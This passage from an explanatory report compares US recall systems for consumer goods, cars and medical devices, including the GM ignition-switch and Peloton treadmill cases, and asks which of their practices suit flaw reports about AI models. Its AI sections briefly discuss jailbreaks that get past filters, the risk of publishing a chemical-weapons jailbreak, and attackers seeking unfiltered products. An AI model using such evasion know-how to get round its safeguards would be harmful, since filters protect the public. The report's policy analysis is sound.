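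Listing each count on a separate line in the quarterly report makes it harder for a manufacturer to mislead readers with a percentage. Suppose a recall covers 10,000 cars. Dealers have repaired 6,000 and inspected another 200 that needed no repair, and 800 are unreachable. The completion rate is 62%, or 67% if the manufacturer leaves out the unreachable cars. Both figures are defensible, and a reader of the report can calculate either.

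Owners can look up their car on NHTSA's *Recalls* page by vehicle identification number or by make and model. This helps those who bought the car second-hand and never received a recall letter.

Remote software updates follow the same basic rules. In 2024, Tesla fixed a problem with tyre-pressure warnings in about 700,000 cars before it issued the formal recall notice, according to the Chinese car news agency 网通社 (2026). NHTSA still treated the fix as a recall, and its website began to record recalls that manufacturers had completed through software. A manufacturer must therefore file the recall paperwork even if it has already fixed a safety defect remotely. The agency discussed remote recalls at a meeting in November 2026, including how they should apply to self-driving cars, and took public comments until 5 December.

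NHTSA is also offering states $1.5 million in grants to put recall notices in registration renewals. Garner-Bunch (2026) points out in *NHTSA funding could help truck owners catch safety recalls sooner* that earlier notice could help small trucking businesses schedule repairs and avoid unexpected downtime.

Nobody formally closes a car recall. NHTSA closes its investigation, and the manufacturer eventually stops sending progress reports, but a car that still needs the repair stays on the recall lookup page. The owner can usually get the repair free, because the manufacturer has to pay for it unless the car was more than 15 years old when the manufacturer gave notice of the recall.

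### The medical device complaint file

Medical device makers have to record and evaluate complaints even if the customer never contacts a government agency. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still requires them to keep a file of complaints under the regulation that replaced its old quality rules on 2 February 2026. That regulation is built around ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers. A complaint can be written, electronic or spoken, so a phone call to customer support counts if the caller alleges that a device is unsafe or doesn't work properly.

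The maker must evaluate the complaint, decide whether to investigate and determine whether to tell the FDA. If it doesn't investigate, it must document why. For complaints that it investigates or has to report, the record must include:

- the device and its identification number
- the date the complaint arrived
- the complainant's name and contact details
- what went wrong
- any corrective action
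- any reply to the complainant.

"Any reply" doesn't require the maker to send one, but an FDA inspector can read the file and ask why a serious complaint received neither an investigation nor an answer. If the maker closed a complaint after one failed attempt to reproduce the problem, the file would at least contain a reason that the inspector could question.

Under the FDA's medical device reporting rules, a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. The 30 days start when any employee becomes aware of the event. Suppose Omar phones the maker of his insulin pump on 1 March 2027 to say that it gave him a double dose and he ended up in hospital. The maker has until 31 March to report this, even if the support agent who took the call forgets to pass it on.

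The same 30-day limit applies to malfunctions that haven't hurt anyone but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. If Omar had noticed the wrong dose on the screen and stopped the pump in time, the maker would probably still have had to report the malfunction. The limit falls to five working days when the maker learns that an event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or when the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports.

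Hospitals must report deaths linked to a device to both the FDA and the maker within 10 working days, and serious injuries to the maker within the same period. Omar and his doctor may also report directly to the FDA through its MedWatch programme. The FDA acknowledges these voluntary reports, but generally contacts the sender again only if it needs more information.

The FDA publishes reports about medical devices, without patients' names, in a searchable database long known as MAUDE. A report doesn't prove that the device caused the injury, and under the rules, filing one isn't an admission of fault. This protection is broader than the one for reports of lawsuits over consumer goods, because it covers the safety report itself.

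### How the FDA classifies and ends a recall

Device makers start most recalls themselves. The FDA can request one, and can order one if there is a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. In a recall, the maker may take the device back or correct it where it is, for example by updating its software. A maker that corrects or removes devices to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting. If it decides that a correction doesn't need reporting, it must keep a record of why.

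FDA staff then assess the danger. They consider whether anyone has already suffered harm, which patients face the greatest risk, and how likely and how serious further harm would be. The FDA assigns one of three classes:

| Class | Danger from using the device |
|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm |
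| III | Harm is unlikely |

The maker can offer its own assessment, but the FDA chooses the class. Omar's pump would probably be in Class I, because an insulin overdose can kill.

A recall's class helps determine how thoroughly the maker must check that customers received the warning and acted on it. The FDA's recall rules describe five levels of effectiveness check, from contacting every customer to contacting none. For a maker that supplied 500 hospitals, the highest level would cover all 500, while the two lowest levels that still involve checks would cover 50 or 10. The FDA may also contact some of the hospitals itself, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on the maker's results.

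The maker sends status reports, usually every two to four weeks, listing how many customers it notified, how many replied, how many didn't, how many devices it has corrected or recovered, and what its checks found. Counting the customers who didn't reply is especially useful because a hospital that never opened the letter could otherwise look the same as one that had no affected pumps.

The maker can ask the FDA to terminate the recall but can't end it alone. The FDA must determine that the maker has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the product, and that it is reasonable to assume the product has been removed or corrected to a degree that matches the danger. It then notifies the maker in writing. Recalls appear in the FDA's weekly enforcement report and its online database, which also shows when the FDA terminated them.

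This is the clearest closing rule of the three systems, but it doesn't guarantee that every dangerous device is gone. A manufacturer might make every reasonable effort and still fail to find a pump that someone sold online. The FDA can also end the recall without Omar's consent and without telling him.

### The EU's rule for ordinary products

The EU requires something like the device complaint file for most consumer goods. Under its General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, manufacturers must give consumers a channel for complaints, investigate those about safety and keep an internal register of them. The US has no such general duty for products like Lena's heater, although a company that ignored complaints would risk missing the 24-hour deadline.

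The EU register is internal, so Lena couldn't read it. In the US, she could read her own report and other people's, but might never learn whether the maker had investigated. A system could combine the two approaches by requiring an investigation and publishing the complaint.

| | Consumer goods (CPSC) | Cars (NHTSA) | Medical devices (FDA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can open a case | Anyone can complain; companies must report hazards; CPSC can investigate | Anyone can complain or petition; manufacturers must report defects; NHTSA can investigate | Anyone can complain to the maker or the FDA; makers and hospitals must report certain events |
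| Main deadlines for the maker | 24 hours to report, after up to 10 working days to investigate if unsure | 5 working days to report a defect, then 60 days to notify owners | 30 days to report a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction, or 5 working days in urgent cases |
| Who can close it | CPSC staff, often at the company's request | NHTSA closes investigations; recalls have no formal end | The maker closes complaints and records its reasons; the FDA terminates recalls |
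| What the complainant is told | Confirmation, but no guaranteed decision | Reference number for a complaint; decision within 120 days for a petition | Acknowledgement from the FDA; no guaranteed reply from the maker |
| What the public sees | Complaints, makers' comments, recalls and progress data | Complaints, investigations, reasons for denying petitions, recalls and repair totals | Event reports, recall class and status, but not the maker's complaint file |

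## How well do recall systems work, and which of their practices suit AI?

US recall agencies often miss their own deadlines, and many dangerous products stay in use long after a recall. Outsiders know this because companies have to count their repairs and government auditors can read the agencies' files. So far, neither check applies to how AI developers handle the reports they receive.

### Recalled products in people's homes

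CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives an overall correction rate (CPSC's name for the completion rate) of 65% for 865 consumer-goods cases that closed in fiscal years 2014 to 2016. This figure combines goods in warehouses and shops with goods that people had already bought, which are much harder to recover. Suppose a recall covers 10,000 heaters, with 6,000 still with the maker or in shops and 4,000 in homes. If the company corrects all 6,000 but only 500 of those in homes, the overall rate is 65%, while the rate in homes is 12.5%.

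Two other figures suggest that the rate in homes is low. CPSC told Congress that, in a study of 32 recalls, on average only about 25% of the people believed to be using a recalled product contacted the company. For its *KID Recall Reality Report* (2024), the safety nonprofit Kids in Danger requested the progress reports for 96 recalls of children's products from 2022, but received only 34 with at least nine months of usable data. WHIO reported that owners and companies had returned, repaired or destroyed 22% of the items.

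Kids in Danger concluded that about 78% of the products were still in homes or childcare centres. That figure is probably too high, because people throw cheap products away without asking for a refund. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* makes this point in criticising CPSC for judging recalls only by their correction rate. GAO also found that, for recalls that closed between February 2016 and May 2020, only 61% of companies had submitted more than three quarters of their monthly progress reports.

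### Old cars and late repairs

Car recalls do better, at least for new cars. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers recalls from 2010 to 2022 and measures each one after five quarters of reporting. The major manufacturers had repaired about 61% of the vehicles by then. For recalls from 2018 to 2022, the rate depended heavily on age:

| Age of the oldest vehicle in the recall | Completion rate after five quarters |
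|---|---|
| 0–3 years | 84.1% |
| 4–9 years | 62.6% |
| 10 years or more | 34.2% |

New cars go back to the dealer for warranty work, and the dealer knows who owns them. Older cars change hands and go to independent garages. Age may have a larger effect than the table suggests. Manufacturers don't break their totals down by model year, so a recall of mostly new cars counts as old if it includes one old model.

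Fewer vehicles also get repaired when the repair is delayed. When manufacturers offered it within 60 days of reporting the defect, about 67% of vehicles were repaired, compared with about 45% when owners had to wait a year. The enormous Takata air bag recalls may explain some of that gap, because they involved old cars and a shortage of parts.

NHTSA leaves exported, stolen and scrapped vehicles out of the calculation, and it can't verify the manufacturers' counts. It also warns readers in *2025 annual recall completion rates* (2025) not to compare manufacturers, since some had trouble getting parts. Despite these weaknesses, the agency can identify which kinds of recall go badly.

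### What auditors found at NHTSA and the FDA

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General examined 35 NHTSA defect investigations and found that 33 had missed the agency's time targets (*NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*, 2023).

| Type of case | Target | Average days open, 2018–2019 sample | Average days open, 2021 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 days | 617 | 296 |
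| Engineering analysis | 365 days | 1,001 | 307 (one case) |
| Petition from the public | 120 days | 339 | 175 (one case) |

The comparison that makes NHTSA seem much faster is unreliable. Half of the 2021 cases were still open when the auditors looked, and cases from 2021 had had less time to run than cases from 2018. Open cases are censored, meaning their final length is unknown, so the averages for both samples understate how long investigations take.

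The law requires NHTSA to answer petitions within 120 days, but the agency took 331 days to tell one petitioner that it had granted the request and 695 days to deny another. Staff blamed the delays on a surge in correspondence, slow replies from manufacturers and, for denials, the time managers needed to word the reasons tactfully.

The records were also poor. Documents were missing from 22 of the 24 applicable files in the earlier sample, and 74 of 182 possible defects under review had no priority score. In one case, NHTSA decided not to investigate because it understood from discussions that the manufacturer would act soon. Four months later, the manufacturer had done nothing and couldn't remember the discussion.

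Recalls can happen quickly even when investigations are slow. In 2019 NHTSA opened 88 investigations but oversaw 966 recalls, partly because manufacturers often agree to a recall before a formal investigation starts. NHTSA fully accepted 10 of the 12 recommendations.

The FDA's delays come mostly at the end of a recall. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) covers 3,934 recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The FDA aims to terminate a recall within three months after the manufacturer completes it, but missed this goal 74% of the time. This measure is lenient, because GAO counted three months as 90 business days, which is more than four calendar months. For the most dangerous class of recalls, termination took an average of 263 business days.

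FDA officials told GAO that they often don't read manufacturers' status reports or check in person because they don't have enough staff. They concentrate on the most dangerous recalls and the early steps. These priorities are sensible, and the average time to classify the most dangerous recalls fell from 45 business days in 2020 to 32 in 2024. But as a result, a recall can stay open for a year after the manufacturer has finished its work, and patients can't tell whether the device is still unsafe or the paperwork is late.

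The FDA has not used its power to order a recall since 1992. Manufacturers almost always act first, perhaps because they know the power exists. However, officials say the FDA can't make manufacturers follow its advice on how to carry out recalls they start themselves.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

In some General Motors (GM) cars, a driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock the ignition out of the "run" position. This stopped the engine, disabled the power steering and power brakes, and kept the air bags from inflating in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million. By September 2015, the defect had been linked to at least 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015).

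GM and NHTSA had evidence of the defect for more than a decade. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) counts 9,266 complaints to NHTSA about the recalled models between January 2003 and the recall. Most of these were probably about other problems, but some described the defect exactly. In September 2003, the driver of a Saturn Ion reported that the engine had shut off three times when a knee touched the keys. NHTSA's contractors filed this under headlight switches. In June 2005, a Chevrolet Cobalt owner sent NHTSA a copy of a letter to GM that explained the cause and said, "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one."

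GM's own reports were also hard to connect. GM filed one employee's account of the defect under "Engine and Engine Cooling", another under "Electrical" and a bulletin to dealers under "Steering".

An outsider was the first to link the Cobalt's ignition switch to its air bags not opening. After a fatal crash, a Wisconsin state trooper searched NHTSA's public complaints, found five about Cobalt ignition switches turning off, and concluded in February 2007 that the switch had probably kept the air bags from opening. GM passed the trooper's report to NHTSA that June. Two NHTSA employees reviewed it, but neither noted the link.

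In November 2007, an NHTSA panel considered a proposal to investigate the air bags. The proposal cited four deaths, 11 injuries and 29 crashes. The panel declined to investigate and recorded no reason. Staff later said the panel had misunderstood how the air bags worked. The panel asked for someone to monitor the problem, but the employee with that job left in 2008 and nobody took over. Another employee suggested reopening the case in 2010, then dropped the idea because the rate of complaints had fallen.

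The process therefore broke down at triage inside NHTSA, and again when no one was left responsible for a rejected case. It also broke down at GM, which admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to the government from spring 2012 to about February 2014 and forfeited $900 million, according to *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*. The admission covers less than two years of an eleven-year history, which suggests that it is hard to prove when a company knew about a defect.

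A published count of complaints would not have exposed the failure. In 2007, NHTSA's air bag investigator found that the Cobalt and Ion had complaint rates similar to those of comparable cars. A better figure would have been the number of rejected investigation proposals that had no written reason or no one assigned to monitor them. The inspector general calculated part of this for 2013, when NHTSA declined to investigate 32 of 56 proposals and documented no justification for 18 of those 32.

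### Peloton's late report

With the Peloton Tread+ treadmill, the regulator had much less chance to act because the company kept its evidence to itself. CPSC's *Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2023), the text of a legal settlement, sets out the agency's account:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | Peloton starts to receive reports of people, pets and objects being pulled under the back of the treadmill |
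| 2019 | More reports arrive, some of injuries; Peloton starts moving a warning label and considers adding a guard |
| 3 March 2021 | Peloton learns that a six-year-old child has died |
| 4 March 2021 | Peloton reports to CPSC; by now it has more than 150 reports, including 13 injuries |
| 17 April 2021 | CPSC warns the public to stop using the treadmill, before Peloton has agreed to a recall |
| 5 May 2021 | CPSC and Peloton announce the recall |

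CPSC also had to subpoena customers' contact details that Peloton had left out of its report. Peloton delivered another 38 treadmills after the recall. It agreed to pay $16.025 million for reporting late and $3.04 million for distributing recalled products, without admitting to either. CPSC (2023) noted that the total exceeded the legal maximum for a single violation.

Peloton's staff evidently read the complaints and understood them well enough to consider a new part. If CPSC's account is right, the failure came in reporting the danger to the government, which would have had a chance to warn other families. A company can therefore respond to a danger internally and still leave its customers exposed to it.

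A quarterly count of entrapment reports, sent to CPSC or published, would have revealed the problem in 2019. Carmakers already send NHTSA similar counts, but somebody has to check them. The inspector general's 2015 audit describes a manufacturer that omitted about 1,700 death and injury claims. NHTSA's director of defect investigations said at the time that the agency relied on the "honor system".

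The penalty came to about $150 for each of the roughly 125,000 treadmills, and whether that would deter a larger company is debatable. The settlement also requires Peloton to keep safety records for at least five years, give employees a confidential way to raise concerns, and send CPSC a sworn report on its compliance every year for five years.

### Do AI developers have anything similar?

Six features of recall systems mattered in these cases and audits. AI developers have partial equivalents for most of them.

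| Recall practice | Closest equivalent for AI | Voluntary or legal? |
|---|---|---|
| A record of complaints outside the company | CERT/CC notices and the AI Incident Database, for selected cases; California's confidential portal for critical incidents | The first two are voluntary; the portal is legal |
| A deadline for telling the government about a danger | Deadlines in California and the EU, usually after serious harm; none for a dangerous flaw that has hurt nobody | Legal |
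| A duty to record why the company took no action | No general duty; providers in China must tell people the result of a complaint | Voluntary outside China |
| An outside authority that can reopen a case | None for an ordinary rejected report; bounty platforms offer requests for a new decision | Voluntary |
| Completion figures | None for reports that developers receive; Anthropic publishes patch totals for flaws it reports to others | Voluntary |
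| Penalties for failing to act or report | Enforcement of the incident-reporting laws; usually none for ignoring an outsider's flaw report | Legal |

The largest gap is in the third and fourth rows. A developer can reject a report like Mira's without writing down why, and she can't ask anyone outside the company for a binding second opinion. The export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 were an emergency power and can't replace a routine appeal.

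### Where a model differs from a heater

A developer can repair a hosted model for all its own users at once. Products that other companies have built on older versions take longer to switch, and those that nobody maintains will probably switch last, much like ten-year-old cars in a recall. A developer could measure recall completion as the share of conversations that run on a repaired version.

That share would still be a poor measure of safety, because a repair to a model may only partly work, whereas a sound new ignition switch fixes the car. Suppose a filter covers 90% of conversations and blocks 95% of the dangerous answers there. It stops 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of dangerous answers, so about one in seven still gets through. Even that figure assumes that dangerous requests are spread evenly, but attackers would look for the products without the filter. A developer should therefore publish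 both the filter's coverage and its failure rate on retests.

Physical defects can be intermittent too. GM's switch slipped only when something hit the key, which is one reason people took so long to understand the fault. But once a service manager knew the trigger, he could reproduce the fault with his knee. A repaired car also usually stays repaired, whereas a fault in a model can return when the developer relaxes a filter or releases a new version. The number of repaired cars in a recall can only go up, while the equivalent figure for a model could fall suddenly.

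Open weights are the files that let anyone run a model on their own computers, and a developer can't recall them once people have downloaded them. The developer should count these copies as unrepaired. If it left them out of its total, as NHTSA leaves out exported cars, it could report a completion rate of 100%. Unlike car owners, who generally want working brakes, some people who download a model want the flaw and will ignore any update that removes it.

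Publication is the hardest practice to transfer to AI. CPSC can publish Lena's complaint about a smoking heater because nobody can use it to harm someone else, but publishing a working jailbreak for chemical weapons could help people make them. Secrecy, however, makes it harder for outsiders to find patterns. The Wisconsin trooper found one because the complaints were public and described knees touching keys. He could not have found it in a ledger of commitment hashes, or in a list that said only "electrical fault".

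Most complaints about AI are more like Lena's than like a report of a weapons jailbreak. A public entry could describe Mira's flaw, for example, without giving the exact prompt. On a few subjects, even a description would help an attacker, so an independent body would need to search the full reports on the public's behalf.

### Which practices to copy

Some recall practices would work for AI developers without changes. The most useful is the duty to record why a company took no action, which device makers already have for complaints they don't investigate. The GM case suggests also recording who will keep watching the problem and when it will be reviewed. This takes little effort and reveals nothing to attackers. CPSC's presumption about what a company should have found out would also work well, because it removes the advantage of leaving an inbox unread. The ban on distributing a recalled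 product would work too, since a developer can at least stop offering a version with a severe, unrepaired flaw, even if old copies remain in circulation.

A right to petition would also suit AI, if petitioners had to supply evidence and the authority had to give reasons for its decisions. But NHTSA's late answers suggest that legal deadlines are hard to meet without enough staff. A new AI authority that promised a decision within 120 days to everyone who filed a report would need staff who could test models, and it would need to publish its delays.

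Other practices need adapting:

- Public complaint databases should hold back dangerous details and delay some entries.
- Reporting deadlines should cover severe flaws that have harmed nobody, as they do for heaters. The law would have to define "severe" narrowly, or developers would send the government every rude answer.
- Completion figures should measure use instead of units, and expire when the model or its filters change.
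- Penalties should apply to concealing a severe flaw or failing to assess it, but not to every jailbreak that gets past a filter. No developer can block them all.

A few recall practices don't suit AI at all. The developer of a hosted chatbot doesn't need to write to each user to arrange a repair, because it can make the repair itself, although users who have already received dangerous advice may still need a warning. Physical retrieval makes no sense for a hosted model and is impossible for open weights. A developer that releases open weights has to do most of its safety testing beforehand, because no recall can undo the release.
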